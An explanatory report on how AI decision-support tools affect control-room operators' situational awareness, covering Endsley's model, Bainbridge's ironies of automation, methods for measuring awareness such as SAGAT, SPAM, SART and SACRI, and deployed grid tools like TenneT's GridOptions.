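# Operators' situational awareness when AI supports decisions in safety-critical control rooms

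## What do control-room operators do, and what is situational awareness?

A control room is a place from which a small crew runs a system too large or too dangerous to watch directly, such as a power grid, nuclear reactor, chemical plant, air traffic network or ambulance service. The operators see the system almost entirely through screens, panels and alarms, and they act on it through controls or by calling someone nearer the equipment. Automatic controllers have done much of the minute-to-minute regulation for decades. Decision support tools instead inform or advise an operator, who still decides. Some are predictive tools, which use process data to forecast, detect faults or rank possible actions. Others are language-model tools, which answer questions, summarise or advise in generated text. The effect of either kind on operators' understanding of events depends on how operators form that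 understanding.

### A shift at the desk

A shift starts with a handover. In *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues (2022) watched operators in the Brisbane room that runs the electricity networks of Queensland, Victoria and Tasmania. The outgoing operators brief the incoming ones on the state of the grid, and each incoming operator then sits at a desk with seven screens. Shifts at Fermilab, the American particle accelerator laboratory, follow a similar pattern. The task analysis in *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) lists five high-level tasks. Operators do the first at the start of the shift and repeat the other four in a cycle until the shift ends, when they help the next crew with the first task.

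The operator's job is most formal in nuclear plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2013 training text, *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, describes a typical American crew. A shift manager is responsible for the whole plant, and a unit supervisor directs two licensed operators at the panels. One watches the panels and makes routine adjustments, while the other handles tests and anything else that would distract the first. Field operators walk the plant, read local instruments, work equipment by hand and report what they observe to the control room. Since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, crews have also had a technical advisor, who gives an independent assessment when conditions become abnormal.

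Operators spend most of a quiet shift monitoring, which is more active than it looks. *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* reports field studies at two plants with different control-room interfaces. Operators at both plants faced largely the same difficulties and had developed largely the same strategies for working around them.

Operators also respond to alarms, which GE Vernova, a reactor vendor, defines in its design documents as signals of a malfunction or deviation "requiring a timely response". Under the NRC manual, an operator who gets an unexpected alarm silences the horn, tells the supervisor which alarm it is, takes any immediate action, checks that no second alarm came in at the same moment, acknowledges the first, and works through the written procedure for it. That procedure includes checking a second instrument to confirm that the alarm is genuine. Crew members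 pass on important messages in three parts: the sender speaks, the receiver repeats the message back, and the sender confirms it. During a reactor trip (a sudden shutdown), alarms arrive too fast for the formal routine, so the crew suspends it and picks out the alarms that point to failing safety equipment or worsening conditions. Afzal and colleagues cite earlier observations of nuclear operators in which more than half the alarms were redundant.

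Written procedures also cover emergencies in great detail, but operators sometimes need their own assessment of the situation as well. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, tested whether following procedures is enough. Up to 11 working crews from each of two plants went through two hard simulated emergencies, a leak of reactor coolant and a loss of cooling, which gave 38 cases on video. In a number of these cases, the procedures did not fully fit what was happening. The crews coped because, while following the procedures, they also formed their own assessment of the situation and planned from it.

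Acting on the system usually takes more than one person. In the pressurised-water reactors described in *The OAPS solution* (2026), a reactor operator looks after the core and a turbine operator looks after the turbine. When the grid dispatcher asks for a change in output, the turbine operator sets the new power target and the rate of change, while the reactor operator changes the amount of boron in the cooling water to keep power balanced between the top and bottom of the core. Crews used to get several hours' notice and could rehearse on a simulation. Because wind and solar are making the grid less predictable, they now sometimes get less than 20 minutes.

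Operators in the Brisbane control room needed to coordinate much more when something went wrong. They spoke little during normal operation but talked a great deal in training exercises based on bushfires, storms and equipment failures, partly because their screens did not show what colleagues were doing, so operators had to describe their own actions aloud. They also had to search hundreds of word-processor files for the right procedure. The study looked closely at one room, but only three operators took part, whose experience ranged from less than a year to nearly thirty years, so it is a weak basis for claims about operators in general.

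### Three levels of awareness

Fighter pilots used the phrase "situational awareness" before researchers adopted it. The standard definition comes from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. *Situational Awareness*, a reference page from IEEE, the engineers' professional body, restates it as perceiving the elements in one's surroundings, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their likely future status. These are three levels, and each depends on the one before.

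A gas tank, for example, should stand at 8 bar and must not drop below 5. The operator reads 7.4 bar on the display, and a minute later 7.2. Perception is knowing the pressure and that it is falling. Comprehension is knowing why. The supply could have stopped, the sensor could be drifting, or a valve could have failed. The operator checks the flow meters, finds gas leaving through a line that should be shut, and concludes that its valve has stuck open. Projection is foreseeing what happens next. At 0.2 bar a minute, the remaining 2.2 bar of margin will last 11 minutes. (A leak slows as the pressure drops, so this straight-line estimate is too short.) If a field operator needs eight minutes to reach the tank and close a hand valve, the crew has three minutes to decide.

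An operator can have one level of situational awareness without another. An operator who reads 7.2 correctly but thinks the sensor is faulty has perception without comprehension, and will not foresee the value crossing the limit. If a forecasting display shows "11 minutes to limit", the operator who reads it has a projection but may not know what is wrong with the tank.

*Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) treats attention and working memory as the critical limits on situational awareness. Experience eases both limits, because practised operators recognise patterns that novices have to piece together. Equipment also limits awareness. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) describes the systems that link the plant to the operator: sensors take measurements, monitoring software evaluates the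 signals, control software adjusts the plant, a network carries the data, and displays present it. A fault in any of these can distort the information that reaches the operator, who sees the plant only through the displays.

In the NRC training manual, "situational awareness" means a worker's habit of stopping for a minute or two on reaching a job to compare conditions with what the briefing led everyone to expect. Endsley uses the term for a state of knowledge, whatever habits produced it. Critics have also complained that the concept invites circular explanation, in which investigators infer from an operator's mistake that awareness was lost and then explain the mistake by that loss. Researchers can avoid this by measuring awareness separately from performance, for instance by questioning operators during a simulation.

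A rival view treats awareness as distributed across the whole crew and its equipment, so nobody in the room needs to know everything about the tank. The panel operator knows the pressure, the field operator has seen the valve, and the alarm log records the order of events. The crew does well if the right information reaches the right person in time. The Brisbane operators who had to narrate their own actions fit this view, and so do ambulance dispatchers. For *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026), researchers recorded 22 hours of work across day and night shifts to study how two staff kept a single job going between them. The two views differ on an operator who cannot recall the tank's pressure but can find it at a glance. On the distributed view, little is missing, at least until the display fails. Endsley's definition is easier to test, because a researcher can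 question one person and score the answers.

### What a machine can take over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages that can pass from people to machines: gathering data, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. For the tank, a machine at the first stage collects the pressure and flow readings and puts them on one screen. At the second, it works out that a valve has probably stuck and that the limit is 11 minutes away. At the third, it recommends closing the hand valve, and at the fourth, it closes a motorised one itself. Decision support tools operate in the first three stages and leave the fourth to the operator.

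The degree of automation is how much of the task the machine does. It rises when the machine takes on a later stage of the task or does more within a stage. For example, software that recommends one action does more of the choosing than software that lists six. Two tools are easy to compare when one does everything the other does and more, but harder to compare when one analyses more and the other acts more.

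The scheme is useful for description, but Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to comments by the researcher Kaber, doubt that it predicts how operators will perform. After twenty years of realistic simulator studies on complex process control, they report that human factors models have shown little power to predict the outcome.

An operator is "out of the loop" when they have lost track of a process because a machine was handling it. They may be alert and looking at the right screen, but they no longer know what state the process is in or how it got there, and they have to find out before they can do anything useful.

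Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, without enough checking. The second kind is easier to overlook. If a fault detector usually catches leaks, an operator can come to treat the lack of an alert as proof that nothing is leaking.

Mental workload is the share of an operator's mental capacity that the task takes up. *Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room with Plant Technology* describes it as an intuitive idea that is hard to define and measure, and that changes in kind as well as amount with the immediate task. Overload makes operators miss things they should have noticed, but too little work lets their attention drift.

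Calibrated reliance means accepting a tool's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. How often operators agree with the tool is a poor measure of this. If the tool is right 95 times in 100, an operator who accepts everything is also right 95 times but catches none of the five errors. An operator who rejects all five, along with 20 good recommendations, catches every error but loses much of the tool's value.

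### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation can undermine the person supervising it. Bainbridge was writing about process plants and flight decks where automatic controllers handled normal running and a person stood by for trouble. She argued that designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, and then leave operators whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and they include the hardest one, taking over when the process has gone wrong.

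Taking over a process requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves the process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring an automatic system may perform like a beginner. Something is probably wrong when an operator has to take over, so the task calls for someone with more skill and a lighter workload than average.

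Operators also need to know the process, because nobody can work out a response to an unfamiliar fault without understanding how the plant behaves. Bainbridge argued that people develop this understanding by using it and seeing the results, and that they can recall it easily only if they use it often. People mostly forget what they learn in a classroom if they don't practise it. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

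The third loss, running knowledge of the process, bears most directly on situational awareness. An operator in active control keeps in mind not only readings but also the results of earlier predictions and decisions, in a form that helps with the next decision. This knowledge takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in suddenly by an automatic system has not had that time and must either act on very little information or wait.

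Monitoring was supposed to fill the gap, but she thought people were badly suited to it. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Good automatic control can also hide a fault. If a controller feeds more gas into the leaking tank to hold it at 8 bar, the operator sees no drop in pressure until the supply can no longer keep up with the leak.

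Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for a person to check a computer that management installed because it does the job better. The computer weighs more factors, faster, than the operator can follow, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was too weak to make the decision, it is not obvious that it is good enough to approve the computer's.

The five-page paper reports no new experiments and relies on other people's studies. Some of its claims have better support than others, since the vigilance finding came from repeated laboratory work, whereas the point about later generations was a forecast. She also did not claim that automation is always harmful. Operators get plenty of practice on the job where alarms are frequent, so the systems that rarely need a person may require the most training. She also cited experiments in which people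 controlled a single simple loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator.

Bainbridge also considered the arrangement closest to a modern decision support tool, in which the computer advises and the person acts. She expected operators who follow advice to react more slowly and in a less integrated way than those who can work out the sequence of actions themselves, and to get no practice in working it out. She cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with the computer's help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

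## How is an operator's situational awareness measured?

To test Bainbridge's predictions, researchers must measure what an operator knows at a given moment separately from how well the plant is running, because an operator who fully understands a fault may still be unable to stop it. Most researchers either question operators about the plant or ask them to rate their own awareness. Some also record signals from the eyes, heart or brain.

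### Freezing the simulator

Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) and set out its rules in a chapter of *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995). Researchers first work out everything an operator needs to know to do the job, then write a bank of questions covering all three levels of awareness. The operator then runs a simulated shift. At a random moment, the experimenter freezes the simulation and blanks the screens, and the operator answers a random selection of the questions from memory, guessing where unsure. After a set time, the simulation resumes. The simulator's computer supplies most of the correct answers, and an expert observer supplies the rest, such as the cause of a fault.

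Suppose the simulation freezes when the leaking gas tank is at 7.2 bar. The operator might have to state the pressure, explain why it is falling, and predict whether it will still be above 5 bar in five minutes. An answer of 7.3 bar would count as correct if the researchers had set a tolerance of 0.2 bar. Blaming the sensor for the fall would count as incorrect, and so would leaving that question blank.

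Several of the rules stop operators from preparing. Earlier studies had shown that people predict a freeze if it always follows the same event or comes at the same time. If all the questions concern one part of the plant, operators watch that part more closely, so an apparent gain in awareness may only reflect attention moved from elsewhere. Endsley also advised three to five practice freezes and no freeze in the first few minutes. In her experience, 30 to 60 answers to each question were enough for each design compared, but that many are hard to collect at a plant with few spare crews.

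The usual objection to stopping a simulation to question operators is that the interruption changes what they do. Endsley tested this on six former fighter pilots, who flew 90 simulated missions in total. In a third of the missions they expected no freeze and got none, in a third they expected one that never came, and in the rest they expected one and got it. Neither the number of enemy aircraft they shot down (p = 0.86) nor the number of times they were shot down (p = 0.22) differed significantly between these conditions. This is weak evidence that freezes are harmless in control-room studies, because the analysis counted the 90 missions as independent although only six people flew them, and a non-significant difference in so small a group cannot rule out an effect. Freezes could also change awareness without changing performance, since a question about a valve may prompt the operator to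 check it when the screens come back.

SAGAT is also partly a test of memory, so an operator who relies on glancing at the display can score badly even though, on the distributed view, little awareness is missing. The method is hard to use outside a simulator because a real plant cannot stop for questions. One nuclear study avoided this problem by filming a control room and pausing the tape to question viewers, but Endsley pointed out that nobody knew how a viewer's awareness compares with that of someone doing the task.

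The results depend heavily on which questions are asked. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, used SAGAT in a simulated rupture of a steam generator tube, which lets reactor coolant leak into the steam side of a nuclear plant. Their questionnaire had 46 questions, spread over two planned pauses, about things such as the type of accident, the pressure trend in the damaged generator and the number of pumps running. Only one question, on whether the reactor would shut down, was clearly about the future. The total score therefore barely measures projection, the level of situational awareness that an operator with a forecasting tool may stop practising.

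### Asking while the screens stay on

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running and the displays stay visible. The experimenter signals that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when free. The question might be whether the tank pressure is rising or falling. The experimenter records whether the answer is right and how long it took. Speed matters because the operator is allowed to look at the displays. An operator who already knows the trend answers at once, one who knows which display to check needs a few seconds, and one who is lost has to search. Knowing where to find information therefore counts in the operator's favor, which fits the distributed view.

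A slow answer can also mean that the operator was busy, so SPAM scores partly reflect workload. Operators who can put off a question tend to answer in calm moments, so the experimenter learns least about their awareness during busy periods, when it matters most. Answering the questions also adds to the operator's work.

In a 2021 review of published studies, Endsley favoured SAGAT. Researchers who used it as intended found the difference in awareness they expected in 94% of 64 studies, compared with 64% for SPAM. Six of 15 SPAM studies reported that the questions harmed performance or added workload, while none of 11 SAGAT studies did. But Endsley invented SAGAT, and treating the expected result as correct gives an advantage to any measure that tends to confirm the theory behind it. Critics also objected that she used only positive, statistically significant correlations to estimate how well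 awareness scores predict performance.

Some experiments described as SPAM differ greatly from this procedure. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated formaldehyde plant that 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, ran with different kinds of support. The dataset records SPAM results as ratings from 1 to 5 for monitoring, planning and intervention. Three of the four groups got their questions at around minutes 6, 8 and 12. The group with AI advice got theirs immediately after particular actions, when they had presumably just looked at the relevant part of the plant. The timing alone could therefore explain a difference between that group and the others.

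### Operators' ratings of themselves

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire that operators fill in after the scenario. In the version that Amazu and colleagues used, they rate ten items from 1 to 7. Three items cover the demand on their attention: how unstable, variable and complex the situation was. Four cover the supply of attention, meaning how alert the operators were, how hard they concentrated, how they divided their attention and how much capacity they had left. The other three cover understanding, through the quantity and quality of the information and the operator's familiarity with the situation. With U, D and S as the totals for understanding, demand and supply, the score is

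SART = U − (D − S)

and can run from −14 to 46. The subtraction reflects the idea that people lose awareness when a situation needs more attention than they can give.

Because the formula subtracts demand, a decision support tool can raise the score even when the operator understands less. Suppose an operator works through a hard scenario unaided and reports an understanding of 15, a demand of 18 and a supply of 20. The score is 15 − (18 − 20) = 17. With a tool that does part of the work, the same operator reports an understanding of 12, a demand of 8 and a supply of 20, and the score is 12 − (8 − 20) = 24. The score has risen by seven points, although the operator reports understanding less. Researchers who report only the total can therefore mistake lower demand for a better understanding of the plant.

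SART is easy to administer and doesn't interrupt operators, but they can't report gaps in their knowledge that they are unaware of. An operator who is wrongly certain that a sensor is faulty will rate their own understanding as good. Ratings made afterwards also depend on the outcome, because a crew that saved the plant by luck may remember having known what it was doing. Endsley compared the methods in 2020 and found that SART scores mostly did not correlate significantly with SAGAT or SPAM scores. She argued that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness.

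### SACRI and signal detection

SAGAT came from fighter aviation. In 1995 Hogg and colleagues at the Halden research project in Norway published a version for nuclear control rooms, the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI). Their colleagues Collier and Follesø describe it in the Garland and Endsley volume. With help from operators at the Loviisa plant in Finland, the team chose 35 plant measurements and wrote three questions about each, on the past, the present and the next few minutes, for a total of 105. The questions ask for trends instead of exact values, such as whether the water level in the pressuriser, the vessel that controls reactor pressure, will increase, stay the same or decrease. At each freeze the operators turn away from the screens and answer 12 questions picked by a computer.

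The researchers compare each answer with the simulator's log. Reporting a real change is a hit, and overlooking one is a miss. Reporting a change that did not happen is a false alarm, and correctly reporting no change is a correct rejection. Reporting a rise when the level fell does not clearly fit any of these four categories. The hit rate H is the share of real changes that the operator reported, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of steady values that the operator reported as changing.

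Counting correct answers would not be enough. An operator who says "changed" nine times in ten, whatever the plant is doing, will be right 82% of the time if nine values in ten really have changed. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two conditions apart from a general readiness to report one of them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the mathematics for a range of such measures. SACRI uses one called A′ ("A prime"). When H is at least as large as F, the formula is

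A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F))

Suppose that 20 of 40 questions concern values that have changed, and the operator reports 16 of those changes but also reports four that did not happen. The hit rate H is then 16/20 = 0.8, the false-alarm rate F is 4/20 = 0.2, and A′ = 0.5 + (0.6 × 1.6)/(4 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.875. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores 0.5. An operator who answers "changed" nine times in ten, whether or not the value has changed, has H = F = 0.9 and also scores 0.5.

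The formula for A′ comes from geometry. An operator who becomes readier to report changes will have more hits and more false alarms. Plotting H against F at every level of readiness gives a curve, and the area under it measures how well the operator can tell change from no change. One test gives only one point, here F = 0.2 and H = 0.8, and many curves could pass through it. If the curve flattens steadily as it rises, the area must lie between 0.80 and 0.95, and A′ is the midpoint. Collier and Follesø valued A′ because it does not require normally distributed data. *Triangles in ROC Space* (1996), a history of such measures, disputes the common belief that these measures involve no assumptions about distributions.

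SACRI's first tests involved only two licensed operators and six research staff. The operator who did better on a test of process knowledge also scored higher in all six disturbances, and both operators scored lower as the disturbances got harder. The staff's scores followed the order of competence that the team had predicted, and they fell just after a disturbance began. Unexpectedly, the three better-qualified staff scored 0.81 when a text list of alarms stopped updating and 0.62 when it started updating again. The researchers suspected that the live list, on top of a graphical alarm display, gave the staff too much to take in, but with three people and several comparisons the difference could easily be due to chance. Scores for past, present and future were not significantly correlated, which the team took as a sign that they measured separate parts of awareness, but noisy scores from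 a few questions would show the same pattern. A Halden measure of awareness later became a point of dispute in research on automation failures.

### Signals from the eyes, heart and brain

Questions sample an operator's awareness at only a few moments, whereas sensors can record continuously without interrupting the operator. Eye trackers provide useful evidence about perception by showing where operators look and for how long. An operator who never looked at the tank pressure probably doesn't know it, but one who looked may not have taken in the number, and the recording doesn't show whether they understood why it was falling. Of ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it, only four found a significant correlation. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond to light, and heart rate changes with stress as well as workload.

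*Rapid Mental Workload Detection of Air Traffic Controllers with Three EEG Sensors* (Li, Zhu and Shao, 2024) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, to classify the workload of 41 licensed controllers. They handled simulated traffic of up to 6, 21 or 30 aircraft, and a busy scenario with debris on the runway. The software classified workload without error for 34 of the controllers and was at least 98.6% accurate for the rest. However, it had learned to tell the scenarios apart, and the labels did not reflect whether a controller had understood the danger on the runway. All the controllers also did the scenarios in the same order, which the researchers chose because it made the EEG data easiest to separate, so the software may have learned partly from tiredness or time spent in the session.

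Low workload is not reliable evidence of good awareness, even though overload harms awareness. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. But an expert who sees at once that a valve has stuck has a low workload, and so does an operator who has stopped following the tank because a tool is monitoring it. Their pupils and heart rates could look the same. Decision support tools are meant to reduce workload, so a study that finds lower workload has shown that the tool worked as intended, but it still has to measure what the operator knows.

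### Predicting awareness with a model

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate awareness in nuclear control rooms without questioning operators. They began with 212 reports of events at Chinese nuclear plants between 2007 and 2021. Five experts rated each event from 1 to 5 on 11 factors: teamwork, training, procedures, interface, task complexity, automation, organisation, available time, working environment, attention and stress. The team then built a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities updated step by step. At each step, the probability that the operator has adequate awareness depends on the 11 factors, and stress and attention also depend on their values at the previous step. The network updates its estimate of stress from skin conductance and its estimate of attention from pupil size.

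They tested the network on 41 people, 33 of them licensed operators. Teams of two or three worked on the tube rupture for about 25 minutes. The predicted probability of adequate awareness fell from 0.778 at the start to 0.762 at the end. The predictions came within 5% of the SAGAT scores and did not differ significantly from the SART scores (p = 0.385).

Neither comparison shows much. The predictions barely varied, and a model that always predicted 0.77 would have matched the SAGAT scores about as closely. The paper lists SAGAT and SART scores for four stages of the accident, although the crews answered SAGAT questions at only two pauses and filled in SART once, at the end. The team also took the p-value as proof that the predictions and self-ratings were equivalent, but failing to find a difference in 14 values is not evidence of equivalence.

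A separate neural network predicted SART ratings from the 11 factors, with an average error of 13.8% for overall awareness. Errors ranged from 1.6% for understanding to 19.6% for demand. Even a perfect network would predict only how operators rate their own awareness. In the Bayesian network, poor training and stress were the factors most closely tied to lost awareness, while automation mattered little. That ranking partly reflects experts' judgements of each factor's importance, which were used to set the network's probabilities.

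### When the measures disagree

A predictive tool might show "valve stuck open, 11 minutes to limit". The operator feels well informed and unhurried, so the SART score goes up. Asked live how much time remains, the operator answers quickly and correctly because the number is on the screen. Asked which flow reading points to the valve, the operator answers slowly or wrongly, having never had to look. In a freeze, the same operator might not remember the pressure at all. All these results could be accurate. SART measures how the operator felt about the whole scenario, whereas a live question tests one piece of knowledge at one moment, with help from the display, so neither can replace the other.

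A sound study of a decision support tool therefore needs some questions that the operator cannot answer by reading out the tool's advice, such as why the pressure is falling or what would happen if the valve closed. It should score perception, comprehension and projection separately, since a forecast on a screen can improve projection while comprehension gets worse. Every group has to answer the same questions at the same points in the scenario. Self-ratings are still worth collecting as a measure of confidence, because an operator who is sure of a wrong diagnosis has little reason to check it. Workload needs its own measure. Garland and Endsley's volume includes the cautious suggestion of running half the trials without freezes, to see how people perform without interruptions. Some of those trials should include a fault that the tool misses or misdiagnoses, since an operator with a reliable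 tool can perform well for a long time without knowing what the plant is doing.

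## Which predictive tools are in use, and how do they change routine work?

The use of predictive tools in live control rooms is most advanced on electricity grids, where operators already planned around forecasts of demand and weather. Elsewhere, much of the control-room AI that vendors and researchers describe is still at the stage of a prototype, a simulator experiment or an unsigned contract.

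### What is running in 2026

Many of the grid uses are modest. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) lists demand forecasting and setting maintenance priorities, and reports that outputs that vary in quality or can't be audited are holding back wider use. One expert said that most utilities would be unable to trace afterwards which information an AI system had used, how it had acted on it, or why. That would make a bad recommendation hard to investigate.

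Some grid operators already use machine learning. *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control* (De Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) summarises recent papers for CIGRE, an international association of power engineers. In the Nagano region of Japan, neural networks and other trained models recommend voltage settings. In operation, they kept voltages within target with far fewer adjustments to equipment. MISO, an American grid operator, uses machine learning to forecast uncertainty and decide how much reserve power to hold. The summaries report effects on the grid but include no measure of what the operators understood. The report also describes a fault classifier for transmission lines, which its developers designed for real-time use but do not report running live.

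Several grid operators also have software that searches for better ways to route power. According to NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, such tools are partly developed and operational at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States. NESO found that control room operators seldom run the simulations themselves; a support team mostly does this and then advises them. The German project *InnOpTEM* is still developing its approaches, and the US Department of Energy's funding for real-time operator support, described in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026), is also for future tools.

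The most prominent predictive tool in American air traffic control is SMART, a system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants but does not yet have in use. Accounts of its purpose differ. The Next Web's *Palantir, Thales, and a startup are competing to build the FAA’s predictive* (2026) describes software that would predict conflicts between aircraft two hours ahead instead of 15 minutes, which could bring it close to controllers' own work. By June 2026, the aviation magazine FLYING was describing SMART as a tool solely for long-term planning and reporting that a decision on the contract was near. Meanwhile, controllers have received a tool that improves their view of current traffic. In September, the FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Milestone in Air Traffic Control* (2026) announced the 100th installation of a system that tracks aircraft and vehicles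 on the airport surface but does not predict their movements.

Swiss rail dispatchers have a Rail Control System that monitors traffic and offers alternative routes. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, note that traditional systems of this kind rely on mathematical optimisation. They cite Deutsche Bahn's automatic dispatching assistant as an effort to find better routes faster. Software agents that learn to reroute trains still run in simulators.

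Most of the published evidence on nuclear and process plants comes from research rather than from live systems. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) examined 25 recent studies in depth, including four on nuclear plants and two on chemical plants. One of the nuclear studies tested a reasoning system on the Three Mile Island accident. Only 11 of the 25 studies involved users in the assessment. A literature review misses tools that plants have bought but not published anything about, so there may be more live systems than the research suggests.

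### How GridOptions finds its options

The best-documented live tool is GridOptions, which TenneT uses on the Dutch high-voltage grid. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call it the first AI decision support tool in a transmission operator's control room, although its developers have also called it "one of the first". It is meant to prevent congestion, which occurs when the power flowing through a line or transformer approaches or exceeds its limit.

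Electricity spreads over all the available paths according to how strongly each one opposes the current. Operators therefore cannot directly choose which line carries it, and one line can overload while another has room. They also have to allow for failures. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must keep working after the loss of any single component. Suppose two identical lines run side by side, each able to carry 100 megawatts (MW) and each carrying 60. Each is loaded to 60%, but if one fails, the other must carry all 120 MW, so the N-1 loading is 120%. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, reports that operators may temporarily accept N-1 loadings of 100 to 120%, knowing that at least one possible failure would then cause an overload.

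One remedy is redispatch, in which the grid operator pays power producers to change their output, but this takes time to arrange. Another is to change how the lines connect. A substation can have two busbars, conductors to which its lines attach, joined by a switch called a coupler. Opening the coupler splits the substation electrically in two and redistributes power over the rest of the grid. Switching is cheap because it uses existing equipment, but NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation* points out that the best actions are harder to find by hand once two or three have to be combined.

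The first version of GridOptions covered nine substations in an area with high demand for solar park connections. If each substation had one arrangement with the coupler closed and four with it open, the area would have 5⁹ arrangements, nearly two million. GridOptions allows at most three open couplers, which in this example leaves 5,989. Each still has to be checked for every hour of the day and every possible failure.

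*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how the software plans grid arrangements for the day. It first calculates the power flows for each permitted arrangement, using a fast approximation. It keeps arrangements that stay within limits, favouring those that do so for many hours in a row. It then treats the day as a route map, in which each point is an arrangement at a particular hour and each move to the next hour carries a penalty. The route with the lowest total penalty is a plan. The penalty combines normal loading, loading after a failure, how often operators have to switch, how many couplers are open, and how much changes at each switch.

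Operators may weigh these costs differently from one day to the next, so the software tries many random weightings and finds the best routes for each. This produces too many plans, many of them similar, so the software groups them by the substations they use and picks a few from each group, which leaves 20 to 30 for the day. The simulator that TenneT uses in normal operations then checks these more exactly. Because the grouping preserves variety, an operator can, for example, choose a plan that avoids a substation where a maintenance crew is working, even if the software had no information about the crew. The search does not use machine learning, though the developers mention it as a possible way to speed up later versions.

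### An evening with the tool

Operators use GridOptions mainly in the evening, during the security analysis for the next day, when they can wait about an hour for results. The main table shows each plan's highest loading at each hour, with everything working and after the worst single failure. It also shows how many substations each plan changes and how many couplers it opens. Yellow and red mark loadings above warning thresholds. The operator starts with the default plan, in which every coupler stays closed, looks for overloaded hours, and then brings up the alternatives. A more detailed table shows which lines are affected, and a drawing of each substation shows which switches to move. The operator chooses the plan and arranges the switching.

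TenneT's first deployment used a fixed shortlist of switching plans and recalculated their effects for each new day. Changes to the list were left for occasional review with the operators, perhaps once a month. The developers feared that 20 to 30 new plans every evening would overload operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. The full search for plans was also slow. TenneT calculated that even simple plans could often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20% compared with no switching. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports at least a tenfold speed-up in standard security studies. Faster computing may make a daily search quick enough, but operators will still need time to understand the plans.

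Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, tested GridOptions on all eight senior operators who used it, one at a time in the control room. Each filled in a trust questionnaire and worked through 11 small tasks. Three then used the tool freely on larger tasks and rated its usability and their workload.

| Measure | Operators | Mean score (0–100) |
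|---|---|---|
| Success in the 11 tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust in AI tools | 8 | 69.2 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload (lower means less) | 3 | 0.0 |
| Match with the designers' expected sequence | 3 | 100 |
| Consistency between operators | 3 | 99.3 |

Four operators completed every task unaided, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a task. These are good results for the interface, and testing the whole user group is unusual. But the tasks tested whether operators could find their way through the tool, not whether they could choose a good plan or notice a bad one. The researchers picked two of the three operators in the second round for their strong results in the first. All three gave a workload score of zero, which leaves no room to detect an improvement, and the researchers did not compare this with the same work done without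 the tool.

The study did not measure situational awareness. Nobody asked the operators which line would overload or why, with the screens either blank or visible. Every plan in the test was reasonable, and the researchers suggest testing situations in which the AI gives a worse solution. The study shows that experienced operators can use GridOptions easily, but it does not show how well they understand the grid while using it.

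The researchers mapped the work as a sequence of 20 steps, from deciding to analyse congestion to reading the exact switching actions on the substation drawing. Operators sometimes skipped the last two steps because they already knew the actions. This is sensible when the plan is familiar, but it would be riskier if plans changed every day, because an operator could approve one that resembled a familiar plan but involved a different switch.

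### From watching the grid to judging forecasts

Before tools like GridOptions, software predicted congestion and TenneT's operators worked out what to do about it. GridOptions also suggests remedies, so more of the operators' work is deciding whether a forecast is believable and which remedy suits it. This judgement needs information from outside the tool. Koster observed eight operators over two half-shifts in a TenneT control room and talked with four of them. The operators checked load forecasts against market prices, weather and maintenance schedules, partly to judge whether a predicted overload would disappear without action. They complained that the forecasts, which came out only every one to three hours, were too old to be much use in real time.

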